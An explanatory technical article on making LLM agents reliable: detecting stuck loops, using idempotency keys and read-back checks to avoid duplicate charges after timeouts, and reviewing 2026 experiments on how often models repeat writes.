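If an agent gets stuck at step 20, a limit of 100 steps still lets it waste 80. One way to stop sooner is to ask the model whether the task still looks possible. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on puzzles, web research, software issues and warehouse management. They recorded complete runs, then replayed each one to the model that had produced it. After every step, the model had to estimate how much more budget the task would need or declare it impossible.

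All five models underestimated how much more budget they needed more often than they overestimated it, on every kind of task. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

Even so, stopping at the first "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant produced the largest saving but also wrongly answered "impossible" most often, in 6.6% of its assessments of runs that went on to succeed. Whether the saving justifies the lost successes depends on how much a success is worth, as in the choice between 30 and 50 steps. These figures are calculated from replays, and a live agent would also use tokens for the assessments.

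### How a stuck detector works

Code can check for signs that an agent is stuck without asking the model. If a deterministic program with no outside input returns to exactly the same state, it will repeat itself forever. Repetition doesn't prove that an agent is stuck, because its conversation grows with every step and the model may answer differently next time. A stuck detector therefore relies on partial evidence, and it needs a step limit as a backup for the cases it misses.

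The simplest evidence that an agent is stuck is a repeated tool call. The harness can detect repeats by hashing each call's tool name and inputs into a short fingerprint, which is the same for identical calls, and counting how often each fingerprint appears. It must write the inputs in a fixed order before hashing them, or "customer C, amount 100" and "amount 100, customer C" will get different fingerprints. JetBrains suggests treating a fingerprint that appears more than twice in a run as a sign of a loop.

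OpenHands' *Stuck Detector*, from the open-source coding agent, examines everything since the last message from the user. It has five rules, one of which concerns the context, the text that the model receives. The other four look for the following patterns, with examples here from the invoice agent:

| Pattern | Threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same action gives the same result | 4 times | Four status checks on C's payment all return "pending" |
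| The same action leads to an error | 3 times | Three attempts to charge B all fail |
| The agent sends messages without user input or meaningful progress | 3 in a row | Three messages announce B's charge, but no charge follows |
| Two different pairs of action and result alternate | 6 cycles | The agent looks up C's card and then C's invoice, six times over, with the same two results |

The first rule compares results as well as actions, so it wouldn't apply if the status check returned "20% processed", then "40%" and "60%". Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection*, part of another open-source agent kit, describes a simpler test that compares only calls and their inputs. It would flag the third check even though the payment was progressing. It also flags two alternating calls after two cycles, while OpenHands requires six. Vstorm's rules catch a stuck agent sooner but are likely to raise more false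 alarms.

OpenHands checks only the history since the last user message, so each new user message resets the count. That makes sense when a person has given the agent new information. But if a script tells the agent to continue whenever it stops, and the harness treats this as a user message, the detector may never reach its thresholds.

A check for one call repeating or two calls alternating can also miss a repeated batch of calls. If the model requests the same three calls in every reply, the sequence is A, B, C, A, B, C, which matches neither pattern. The harness can catch this by comparing whole replies instead of single calls.

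### When repetition is right and variety is wrong

Checking on a pending payment is a hard case for all these rules. If the bank takes an hour and the agent checks every minute, OpenHands flags the fourth "pending" reply, although the agent is working correctly. But if each reply includes the time of the check, that irrelevant detail makes every result different, and the first rule may never apply, even if the payment is permanently stuck.

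Harnesses sometimes force agents to repeat actions. In *ProgramBench* (2026), which tests whether models can rebuild whole programs, each action must finish within three minutes. For a longer job, an agent can start a process in the background and keep reading its output file. JetBrains accepts that such checks repeat by design and advises using some measure of progress to confirm a suspected loop.

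A better solution for the invoice agent is to move the waiting into ordinary code. The harness can provide a tool that checks C's payment every minute and returns only when the status changes or an hour has passed. The model then makes one call instead of sixty, and the detector has nothing to flag. The tool needs its own limit, since a step limit doesn't cover a loop inside a single step.

A detector that compares calls can miss a stuck agent that varies its wording. Suppose the agent needs C's billing address, which isn't in any file it can read. It searches for "C billing address", then "address for C's invoices", then "where is C billed". Each search has a different fingerprint, so the detector finds no repetition.

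The harness can check for a stuck agent by recording the state of the task after each step, such as which customers have paid and which details are still missing. If the record is the same after ten steps, the agent is probably stuck. The threshold has to allow for research, since a coding agent may have good reason to read 20 files before it changes anything.

Changes can also be mistaken for progress. The file that Ash watched in *Agents of Chaos* changed at every check, although nothing had been achieved. Gao and Peng describe a more ordinary case. With no step limit, Gemini took 82 steps on a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, after misreading the first error message. It repeatedly rewrote the same function, introduced new errors, fixed some of them and undid its own changes.

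In that run, the files kept changing and new errors kept appearing, so a check for exact repeats could easily have missed the problem. A count of passing tests would have been more useful because it measures progress toward the task's goal. The count is imperfect, though, because a correct repair sometimes breaks several tests before it fixes them all.

Stopping the run at the first warning is often too drastic. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) reports that its program for controlling the cost of coding agents can mistake a difficult but productive task for a failure loop. The program tries to redirect the agent before stopping it, and does not intervene in uncertain cases. OpenRouter lets developers choose among milder responses: a message telling the model that it is repeating itself, a temporary switch to a stronger model, or a refusal to run the repeated call.

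A refusal works well for a search, where the agent loses little if the detector is wrong. Payments need more care, because a second request to charge B 100 dollars could be an accidental repeat or the payment for another invoice. If the two requests have the same inputs, the harness can't use their fingerprints to distinguish these cases.

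## Idempotency and the problem of the lost reply

The client keeps the same identifier when it retries a charge and uses a new identifier for a new charge, which distinguishes an accidental repeat from a second, intended payment. Some operations need no identifier because repeating them does no harm.

### Operations that are safe to repeat

An operation takes a system from a state x to a state f(x). It is idempotent if f(f(x)) = f(x) for every x, meaning that applying it a second time changes nothing.

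Suppose x is the status of B's invoice and f sets the status to "paid". Then f(x) is "paid", and so is f(f(x)). Now suppose x is the total that B has paid and f adds a charge of 100 dollars. Then f(x) = x + 100 but f(f(x)) = x + 200, so adding a charge isn't idempotent.

Idempotency concerns the state of the system, not the reply. If an agent deletes the file `report.txt` twice, the second reply may be an error, but the file is gone either way. "Delete the newest file" isn't idempotent, because the second request deletes a different file.

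*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) explains that in HTTP, the protocol behind most web services, the PUT and DELETE methods are idempotent and POST is not. PUT stores data at an address the client names, whereas services generally use POST to create something new, such as a charge.

Even an idempotent operation can do damage if something else changes the same record between attempts. Suppose the harness sets B's invoice to "paid" but gets no reply, an accountant then marks the invoice "refunded", and the harness retries. The retry changes the status back to "paid". A conditional write such as "set the status to paid if it is still pending" avoids this because it does nothing once the status has changed.

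### What a timeout leaves open

If the request to charge B times out, the charge may never have happened, it may have gone through and the confirmation been lost, or the request may still be in a queue and the service will charge B minutes later. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) calls these outcomes absent, committed and late. Li also lists two others, in which a service completes only part of a batch or a network delivers one request twice.

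Li calls two outcomes "observation-equivalent" if the client gets the same reply under both and every look-up returns the same result until the effect becomes visible. When the request times out, absent, committed and late charges are all observation-equivalent. A look-up will soon show a committed charge, but it can't distinguish a late charge from an absent one until the late one goes through.

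Some error messages are no more informative than a timeout. In *Advanced error handling*, the payment company Stripe advises developers to treat a 500, the generic server error, as indeterminate, because the operation may have had side effects before it failed. A declined card, however, is a definite answer from the service.

Engineers distinguish three guarantees about how many times a side effect happens. Under at-most-once, the harness sends the charge once and never retries, so B pays once or not at all, provided the network never delivers a request twice. Under at-least-once, the harness retries until it receives a confirmation, so B pays once or more. Under exactly-once, B pays one time, whatever the network does. At-most-once may be good enough for a newsletter, and at-least-once for an idempotent status update, but a charge needs exactly-once. Systems usually achieve this by combining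 at-least-once sending with a service that ignores repeated requests.

### What the client sends and the service stores

An idempotency key lets the service recognise a repeat. The client generates the key, typically a long random string, and sends it with the request. Stripe reads it from a header called `Idempotency-Key`. It allows up to 255 characters and advises against using email addresses or other personal data. The service then does roughly the following:

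```
on receiving (key, contents):
    look up the key; if it is new, store it with the contents
    if the key was new:
        response = carry out the charge
        store the response with the key
        return the response
    if the stored contents differ: return an error
    if the first request is still running: return "conflict"
    return the stored response
```

The look-up and storage in the second line have to be a single indivisible operation. Otherwise, if two copies of the request arrive together, B could treat the key as new both times and pay twice.

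Stripe's *Idempotent requests* gives the details for version 1 of the company's interface, which still covers most of its services. The client's retry can meet any of these situations:

| Situation when the retry arrives | What Stripe does |
|---|---|
| The first request charged B | Returns the stored response, with a header that marks it as a replay |
| The first request failed after it began to run | Returns the stored error, even a 500 |
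| Stripe rejected the first request before running it, for example for an invalid amount | Treats the retry as new, because it stored nothing |
| The first request is still running | Returns a conflict error; the client should wait and retry with the same key |
| The key is the same but the amount differs | Returns an error |
| Stripe has deleted the key, which it may do after 24 hours | Treats the retry as new, so B may pay twice |

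Because keys expire, Stripe tells clients to stop retrying 24 hours after the first request. If the outcome is still unknown by then, retrying is unsafe with either the old key or a new one. The client has to look up the payment, inspect the request in Stripe's dashboard or check the webhooks (notifications) that Stripe sent to the client's server.

Once Stripe has stored a 500 error under an idempotency key, retrying with the same key can't charge B twice, but it returns the same 500 every time, even if B has paid. The response therefore doesn't show whether B was charged. Stripe tries to reconcile failed operations after an incident, but this doesn't change the stored response.

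In version 2, by contrast, keys last 30 days, and a retry of a failed request runs it again instead of replaying the error, according to Stripe's *API v2 overview*. This would matter for customer C, whose card the bank declined. Under version 1, the harness would get the stored refusal even after C topped up the account, so it needs a new key for the second attempt. Using a new key is safe only because the bank definitely refused the first charge. Under version 2, the harness could keep one key until the charge succeeded.

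### A draft standard and an advisory hint

Each service sets its own rules for keys. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, has been working on common rules since July 2021, when Jena and Dalal (2021) posted the first working-group version of the header. The version from Jena and Dalal (2025) expired in April 2026, and version 08 did not appear until 22 October. It is still a draft and will expire in April 2027.

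The draft largely matches what Stripe does. A service should return error 409 if the first request is still running, 422 if the client reuses a key with different contents, and 400 if the client leaves out a required key. The last rule would be especially useful for agents, because a model that forgot the key would get an error on its first attempt, before it had charged anyone.

Jena and colleagues also warn that a client can't assume a server will support the key. A service that doesn't recognise the header may ignore it, and then the retry charges B twice even though the harness used the key correctly. PayPal uses a `PayPal-Request-Id` header and Square uses an `idempotency_key` field in the request body, so a harness needs separate settings for each service.

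Agents often reach services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to tools. A tool's provider can label it with an `idempotentHint`. A value of "true" means a client can safely retry a failed call with the same arguments (Model Context Protocol maintainers, 2026). The default is "false", so a harness that follows the specification treats an unlabelled tool as unsafe to repeat.

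The hint is only advisory. A provider can label a tool that makes charges idempotent when it isn't, and the specification requires clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers. The maintainers distinguish hints, which inform decisions, from contracts, which enforce them, and advise developers to use deterministic controls for guarantees. An idempotency key that the service honours is a contract in this sense.

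### Checking before retrying

Many services don't accept idempotency keys, and even with a key the client may need to find out what happened to an uncertain write. It can do this with a read-back, a query to check whether the write took effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) presents a retry procedure built around read-backs.

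The procedure needs a postcondition, a condition on the state of the world that is true if and only if the action has had its full intended effect. For B's charge, the postcondition might be "there is exactly one successful charge of 100 dollars to B for invoice 17". "B has a charge" would be too weak, because last month's payment satisfies it. Mansoor and colleagues similarly note that a database row may exist but lack the right amount, so the check has to cover the amount as well. A developer has to write these conditions by hand for each kind of action, since they don't follow from the tool call alone.

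Stripe lets clients attach their own identifiers to a payment as metadata, which makes such a condition easier to check. If the metadata includes the invoice number, the harness can search for that number and won't confuse the charge with another 100-dollar payment.

A piece of code called a verifier tests the postcondition and returns true, false or unknown. It needs "unknown" because some services are eventually consistent, meaning that a look-up may miss recent changes for a while. If the list of charges can lag by two minutes, a verifier that finds nothing after one minute should return "unknown" instead of "false". A single service may have both kinds of list, as Stripe does. Its main lists are up to date immediately in version 1 but eventually consistent by default in version 2.

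In simplified form, the procedure is:

```
 1  send the charge with key k
 2  for i = 1 to N:
 3      read the reply
 4      if it confirms the charge: return "success"
 5      if it is a definite refusal: return "failure"
 6      if it is ambiguous:
 7          wait, longer in each round
 8          answer = verifier(current state)
 9          if answer is true: return "success"
10          if answer is unknown: go to the next round
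11          if answer is false: send the charge again with key k
12  return "failure"
```

Line 1 sends the charge, and line 2 allows up to N rounds of checking. If the reply is clear, line 4 or 5 ends the procedure. A timeout is ambiguous, so line 7 waits so that a slow charge can go through and a lagging list can update. Line 8 then does the read-back.

If the answer is true, B has paid and only the confirmation got lost, so line 9 returns success without sending anything. If the answer is unknown, the code waits and checks again, also without a second charge. Line 11 retries the payment only if the answer is false, and it uses the same key.

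The procedure as printed has a flaw at the end. Mansoor and colleagues allowed one retry in their experiments (N = 1). If B's first request never arrived, the verifier correctly returns false and line 11 sends the charge again. The loop then ends without reading the second reply, so line 12 returns "failure" even if B has just paid. It also returns "failure" if the verifier returned unknown every time. The code they ran may handle these cases better.

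A false report of failure is dangerous with an agent, because the model will tend to request the charge again. To prevent this, the procedure should read the last reply and run the verifier once more after the loop. If neither shows whether the charge went through, the procedure should return "unknown", and the harness should block further charges to B for that invoice until someone has resolved the matter.

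### Why checking alone is not enough

A true result is reliable if the postcondition is specific enough. A false result is less reliable, because a charge that isn't there now may still arrive. In that case, line 11 is safe only if the service uses the idempotency key to prevent a duplicate charge. Li proves that without a key, even careful checking cannot eliminate this risk.

The proof compares two worlds in which a charge without a key times out at t₀. The service never carries out the charge in the first world, but does so at t₀ + δ in the second. Let λ be the lag before a completed charge shows up in a look-up. Suppose a policy relies only on replies and look-ups and always gets B charged within a time T in the first world. Li's Proposition 1 states that if δ > T + λ, this policy charges B twice in the second world.

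In the first world, the original request never takes effect, so the policy can succeed only by sending the charge again, at t₀ + T at the latest. In the second world, every look-up returns nothing until t₀ + δ + λ. Until the retry, the policy therefore receives the same information as in the first world, so it sends the charge again. The original request also takes effect, and B pays twice.

Suppose the harness checks the list of charges for 10 minutes before it retries, and the list lags by 2 minutes. If the original request goes through after 15 minutes, the harness will have sent the second charge 5 minutes earlier. Waiting 20 minutes would prevent the duplicate charge in this case, but not if the original request went through after 25 minutes.

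The condition δ > T + λ is stricter than the proof needs. If the original request takes effect after nine minutes, it stays invisible until the eleventh, so a retry at ten minutes still produces a duplicate.

A policy can avoid the proposition's conclusion by sometimes leaving the charge undone, but it then gives up on completing the task in the first world, which amounts to at-most-once execution. It can also ask a person who can see more than the look-ups show. If the service guarantees that no request lands more than Δ after the client sent it, the harness can wait for Δ + λ, check once and safely act on the answer. If Δ is an hour and the lag λ is two minutes, the harness waits 62 minutes for each uncertain charge. Li says few services publish such a bound.

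Cancelling the first request would also work if the service confirmed that it had stopped before making the charge. The Model Context Protocol treats a closed connection as a cancellation, but it specifies only that the server should stop work "as soon as practical", so the charge may go through before the server stops.

Checking does not help if the network delivers one request twice. The agent receives an ordinary confirmation, so it has no reason to check, and B has already paid 200 dollars. Only an idempotency key on the first attempt prevents the duplicate payment.

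Li's Proposition 2 shows that keys are enough for exactly-once execution if the service acts on each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The client can then keep sending the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement, and the request will take effect exactly once in all five outcomes. At most one copy takes effect because all copies, including late and redelivered ones, have the same key, and at least one does because the client doesn't stop until it gets an acknowledgement.

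Real services only partly meet these assumptions. Stripe's version 1 keys may disappear after 24 hours, so the client can't retry indefinitely. A stored 500 is the original outcome, but the client can't tell from it whether B has paid. The harness's own step limit or retry cap may also end the attempts before an acknowledgement arrives, in which case the result is at-most-once. Read-back is still useful in all these cases.

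### How to make a key

Proposition 2 assumes that every attempt at the same charge has the same key and that different charges have different keys. Whether this is true depends on how the client makes the key.

Mansoor and colleagues compute the idempotency key as a hash of the agent's identifier, the type of action, its contents and a "timestamp bucket", which is the current time rounded down to some interval, such as ten minutes. Suppose the agent tries to charge B at 09:09:50 and again at 09:10:20. The first attempt falls into the 09:00 bucket and the second into the 09:10 bucket, so the keys differ and B pays twice.

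If the second attempt comes d seconds after the first and the buckets are w seconds long, the chance that the two attempts fall in different buckets is d/w, provided d is less than w and the first attempt comes at a random moment. With 30 seconds between attempts and ten-minute buckets, the chance is 30/600, or 5%. The retry on line 11 isn't at risk, because it reuses the caller's k. The risk arises when the procedure returns a false "failure" and the model makes a new tool call, for which the harness computes a new key.

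The opposite error occurs inside a bucket. Suppose B owes 100 dollars on each of two invoices, and the agent charges both within the same ten-minute bucket. If the request contains only the customer and the amount, the two charges have the same key. The service treats the second as a repeat and returns the stored confirmation of the first. Both charges appear to have succeeded, but B has paid only 100 dollars. No bucket length avoids both errors, because longer buckets make this one more likely and shorter buckets make duplicate charges more likely.

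| How the client makes the key | A retry after a lost reply | Two intended charges with the same contents |
|---|---|---|
| New random key for every request | B pays twice | Both go through |
| Hash of the contents | B pays once | The service drops the second |
| Hash of the contents and a time bucket | B pays once, or twice across an edge | The service drops the second if it falls into the same bucket |
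| One stored key per intended action | B pays once | Both go through |

Storing one key per intended action avoids both errors. Before the first attempt, the harness records the action, such as "charge B for invoice 17", with a random key. For every retry, the harness looks up that key instead of making a new one. The harness should keep this record on disk so that it survives a restart.

Alternatively, Stripe suggests deriving the key from something that already identifies the purchase, such as a shopping cart number. This also stops duplicates when somebody double-clicks a button or two runs process the same invoices, because both attempts produce the same key. Mansoor and colleagues' formula wouldn't do this, since it includes the agent's identifier. The invoice number works well as long as each invoice needs only one payment. If B pays in instalments, the key also needs the instalment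 number.

Automatically generated idempotency keys may not protect an agent. Stripe's code libraries can create a key and reuse it when they retry a request, but only within a single call to the library. If the library gives up and the model requests the charge again, that is a separate call with a new key. Stripe tells developers to generate and store the key themselves if their retries span several calls, as they do for almost every agent with a charging tool.

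MCP's request identifiers don't solve this either. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the July revision, states that a client whose connection breaks must resend its request with a new identifier. A tool that used the request identifier as its idempotency key would treat the retry as a new charge.

### When a model writes the retry

An ordinary program retries a charge by sending the same data again. A model writes each tool call from scratch, so the second request may differ from the first. It might describe the charge as "Invoice 17" and then as "Payment for invoice 17". If the key is a hash of the contents, the new wording produces a new key and B pays twice. If the key stays the same, Stripe returns an error because the contents differ. That protects B, but the error doesn't show whether the charge went through, and the agent may respond by generating a new key.

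Models also mishandle keys when a tool leaves the key up to them. Li observed agents that sent the first attempt without a key and added one only for the retry, so the service couldn't connect the two requests. Other agents changed the key when they retried, for instance by appending "-retry1", and the payment service treats the result as a different key.

Li's proposed remedy is to have the harness pin one key to each intended action and replace any key that the model supplies on a retry. The harness then has to recognise that two differently worded tool calls have the same purpose. For the invoice agent this is easy if the tool takes only an invoice number:

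```
charge_invoice(invoice_number):
    record = stored record for invoice_number
    if there is no such record: return an error
    if record has no key: create one and store it
    send record.customer, record.amount and record.key
```

The customer, the amount and the key come from the company's records, so the model has nothing to reword. It can still name the wrong invoice, but repeating a request for the same invoice is harmless while the key is valid. An email tool can work similarly by storing the first version of the message. If the model rewrites the email on a retry, the harness sends the stored text with the original key.

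Open-ended tasks are harder because nobody has listed the intended actions in advance. If the model requests two similar charges to B, the harness can't reliably determine whether the second is a retry. A cautious rule is to hold the second request until the outcome of the first is known. The harness can then ask the model or a person whether the second charge is a separate one. This will sometimes delay a legitimate payment.

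Some services, such as ordinary email, accept no idempotency key. When a read-back finds nothing, the harness must then risk either repeating the action or leaving it undone. Retrying makes sense for the message to finance, because a second copy is only a minor nuisance. For a charge to B without a key, it is usually better to stop and ask a person to check, because a late payment is easier to correct than a double one.

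## Experiments on who prevents duplicate actions

When a charge times out, an agent may repeat the charge, check whether the first one went through, or ask a person. What happens next can depend on the model, the harness or what the payment service offers. Li compared these three factors in Limbo, a test environment that simulates services and deliberately makes some requests go wrong.

### How Limbo works

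Limbo has six services, which handle social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, database rows and software deployments. Agents work on twelve kinds of task. In one, which is almost the same as the invoice example, the agent must charge two or three customers and notify finance. The longest needs about ten writes (requests that change something), so Limbo can't show how errors build up over hundreds of steps. Every task ends with a sentence asking the agent to make each action happen exactly once.

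Li uses "contract" to mean what a service promises about a tool, such as whether the tool accepts an idempotency key. Of the eleven kinds of write that are unsafe to repeat, only charges and posts on one of four social platforms accept a key. An agent can look up most writes afterwards, but some look-ups lag by two or three minutes, and one platform has no look-up. The agent can also wait on a simulated clock or ask a simulated operator, who knows what happened and answers after 15 simulated minutes.

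Limbo has twelve kinds of fault. These five can lead to duplicates:

| Fault | What the agent receives | What the service does |
|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | Timeout | Carries out the request |
| Misleading error | Error 500 | Carries out the request |
| Partial batch | Timeout | Carries out the first half |
| Late commit | Timeout | Carries out the request 90 seconds after the agent sent it |
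| Redelivery | Normal confirmation | Carries out the request twice |

The other seven are a late commit with a variable delay, a timeout and a 500 error that both leave the action undone, and four plain refusals, such as an outage.

Code grades each run against a ledger of everything the services did. A run counts as an exactly-once success if every required effect happened and no effect happened more times than it should have. A double charge is a duplicate even if the agent refunds it later.

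Li collected 25,930 runs with nine models from five companies, including Microsoft, Li's employer. Most runs used a minimal harness, and the rest used one of three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes Agent or Codex CLI. The paper is a preprint, and Li promises to release the code and data only when it is published, so nobody else has been able to repeat the experiment yet.

Li's duplicate rates apply to runs in which a fault occurred, and Limbo can't show how common each fault is. If one charge in 10,000 were a late commit, a model that duplicates 56% of late commits would duplicate about one charge in 18,000 because of them.

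### Where checking works and where it fails

Li treats six of the nine models as frontier models. After a lost acknowledgement, these six made a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always looked up the write before doing anything else. After a misleading 500 error, the rate was 8%. Two weaker models made duplicates in 18% (Microsoft's MAI-Code 1.1 Flash) and 47% (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini) of these cases. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini received a 500 error from the email service and immediately sent the same email again, although the first had gone out.

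The frontier models did far worse on faults that a look-up couldn't settle, making duplicates in 56% of runs with a late commit and 74% of runs with a redelivered request. The table gives the duplicate rate for each model, with the three faults that a look-up can settle combined in one column.

| Model | Lost acknowledgement, misleading error or partial batch | Late commit | Redelivery |
|---|---|---|---|
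| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |

The ninth model, GPT-4.1, completed only 87% of its runs, so Li leaves it out of the combined figures.

The redelivery column hardly varies because the agent has nothing to react to. In the remaining quarter of runs, the write was presumably idempotent or the agent had sent a key with its first request.

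With late commits, the model's choices still matter. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 published a LinkedIn post and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find its own and published again. The first post then appeared 90 seconds after the original request. Given the same task and fault, GPT-6 Astra asked the operator, and only one post appeared. Astra has the lowest duplicate rate for late commits, at 25%, but the estimate is imprecise (95% interval 13 to 42%) because there were only twelve kinds of task.

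All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a late write still made a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using look-ups with a documented lag, and they waited out that lag from the moment of the error. But the lag starts only when the service carries out the request, and the agents couldn't know when that would be. Agents that never repeated the write achieved exactly-once success in 99% of 84 runs.

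When the original request had never taken effect, agents completed the task in 99% of runs and made duplicates in 0.6%. This suggests they weren't avoiding duplicates simply by doing nothing, which a benchmark like this could reward.

Li took the idea of testing matched outcomes from Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026), which pairs identical timeouts, one where the service has carried out the request and one where it hasn't. According to Li, Sun tested five models on 81 software engineering templates, and they retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key. Sun's models did much worse than the frontier models in Limbo, perhaps because they were weaker or because Limbo's tasks explicitly ask for exactly-once behaviour. Sun did not test look-ups that lag.

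The number of decisions an agent gets may also affect how often it duplicates actions. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a single decision after a timeout. In one control experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol chose to leave the matter unresolved in all 128 trials. In Limbo, where it could make up to 40 tool calls, the same model made duplicates in 65% of late commits. The tasks and settings differ, but a model that first leaves a write unresolved can still repeat it a few steps later.

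### How much depends on the model and how much on the service

Li also estimated how much each factor matters, using a statistical model that takes the language model, the kind of fault and the contract of the write and predicts whether a run will contain a duplicate. McFadden's pseudo-R², a score from 0 to 1, measures how much better the model predicts this than the overall duplicate rate alone. Li then divided the score among the factors with a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors in every possible order and averages each one's contribution.

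Suppose, with invented numbers and only two factors, that the contract alone scores 0.50, the language model alone 0.10, and both together 0.56. The contract contributes 0.50 if it is added first and 0.46 if it is added second, an average of 0.48. The language model contributes 0.10 or 0.06, an average of 0.08. The contract's share is therefore 0.48/0.56, or 86%, and the language model's is 14%.

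These are the shares that Li found for the two classes of fault:

| Factor | A look-up settles the matter | A look-up can't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 53% | 8% |
| Contract of the write | 30% | 81% |
| Kind of fault | 18% | 10% |

Which model was running best predicts whether a run contains a duplicate in the first class, while what the service offers is the best predictor in the second. The 53% is the share of variation explained by the choice of model, not the share of duplicates that models caused. It also depends on which models Li included, because models that behave alike can't explain much variation. In a second experiment with only frontier models, the language model's share in the first class fell to 39% and the contract's rose to 42%.

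Li registered hypotheses and analyses before the main experiment but added the split into two classes later. In the planned analysis, which combined both classes, the kind of fault accounted for 56%, the contract for 36% and the model for 9%. The split is reasonable because no look-up can reveal a request that is still on its way, but since it was unplanned, its results need replication more than those of the planned analysis.

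The harness explained 3% of the variation in the first class and none in the second. Overall duplicate rates were 26–30% in all four harnesses. Li had expected the harness to explain at least 10%. However, the harnesses all received the same preamble and used only Limbo's tools where possible, which removed some of the differences between them.

Surprisingly, when a timeout or error hid a completed write, frontier models made duplicates in only 13% of runs if the contract offered no look-up, compared with 28% if it offered an up-to-date one and 31% if the look-up lagged. Without a look-up, they asked the operator in 87% of runs, whereas with one they relied on an empty result. The low rate depends on having an operator who always answers correctly, and few companies have someone on call to investigate every timeout.

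### Keys on every write

To test the contract directly, Li changed the services so that every write that is unsafe to repeat accepted an idempotency key. The only other change was to the tool descriptions, which explained the new input. Four models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MAI-Code 1.1 Flash) then attached a key in 98% of runs with a fault. Their overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

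| Fault | Duplicates with the original contracts | Duplicates with keys on every write |
|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 9% | 4% |
| Misleading error | 21% | 6% |
| Partial batch | 25% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 7% |

This experiment also came after the preregistration, but the change is large and appears for every fault. With GPT-5.6 Sol, duplicates fell from around 36% to zero in all four harnesses.

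The remaining late-commit duplicates came from agents that used keys badly. In 432 runs, the agent repeated the write with its original key, and none produced a duplicate. In another 56 runs, the first attempt had no key, and 68% produced a duplicate. Two agents changed the key for the retry, and both made duplicates. IdempotencyBench, a benchmark by Gopnal Swamy (2026), had suggested that keys prevent duplicates only if they stay the same across retries. According to Li, its results came from scripted agents, which can show the effect of a bad retry but not how often a model makes one.

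Whether a model reuses the right key can depend on small details of the prompt. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the service's rules, the valid key for a timed-out request and a second, useless key. Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 trials when the prompt called the useless key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". In the other 30 trials, Luna used the useless key 11 times and gave up 19 times. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly every time. The experiment covered only four software tasks, with reasoning switched off, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. A harness that manages the keys itself avoids the problem.

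In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit from keys on different tasks. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 carry out twelve workflows in which the service made a change but the confirmation never arrived. The client sent keys in both of the conditions compared here. The agents recovered in 33% of runs when the services in only three workflows used the keys, and in 97%, with no duplicates, when the services in all twelve did. These percentages count only runs in which the agent could complete the same task when there was no fault.

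Most of the 21 remaining failures came from empty or invalid model replies before any tool call, which no key could have prevented.

UndoBench also shows that keys can fail when a change is interrupted halfway. Sah and colleagues interrupted changes this way in four workflows, and sending a key with each call recovered none of 315 runs, because the service had to repair a half-finished state before a retry could work. Code that checked before retrying recovered only one of the four workflows. In a workflow with Git, a program that tracks versions of code, the interrupted operation left behind a lock file that prevented Git from continuing. In Limbo, by contrast, keys reduced partial-batch duplicates from 25% to zero because Li's simulated services resume an interrupted batch where it stopped, which a real service that accepts keys may not do.

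### Waiting instead of using keys

Without idempotency keys, the harness can wait before it checks and retries. Li tested this on late commits with a fixed delay of 90 seconds and with delays that varied between 40 seconds and two hours. The table shows exactly-once success and the average simulated length of a run.

| Policy | Delay of 90 seconds | Delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No extra rule | 39%, 2.9 minutes | 34%, 2.8 minutes |
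| Wait 1 minute | 43%, 3.2 minutes | 42%, 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99%, 3.8 minutes | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99%, 6.2 minutes | 67%, 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84%, 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write | 91%, 0.9 minutes | 92%, 0.9 minutes |

Waiting works very well when the delay is short and known. A two-minute wait was more reliable than idempotency keys as the agents used them, and added about one minute per run. When delays varied, waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16% of runs because some requests took longer than that.

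A wait of slightly over two hours would have covered every delay in this test, but few real services publish a maximum delay. The success rates for variable delays also depend on the distribution Li chose, which may not resemble the delays of any real payment service.

### Retries and guards that the model doesn't control

Some client software retries a failed request automatically, before the model learns of the failure. Li tested a version that retries up to three times after timeouts and server errors. Exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%, and the four models scored almost the same, 48 to 51%, because the client retried before the more careful models could check whether the action had already gone through. Sah and colleagues found much the same with two small Llama models. When the harness repeated failed calls up to three times, 53% of runs with a lost confirmation contained a duplicate.

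The harness can therefore matter a lot, even though Li's three production harnesses gave similar results. An automatic retry is safe if it reuses an idempotency key that the service honours.

The opposite approach puts code between the model and the service, and that code checks before every retry. Mansoor and colleagues tested their procedure in 300 runs with one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. In one simulated task, the model had to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, the procedure reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on the first task and from 76% to 20% on the second. Successful activations rose from 64% to 100%.

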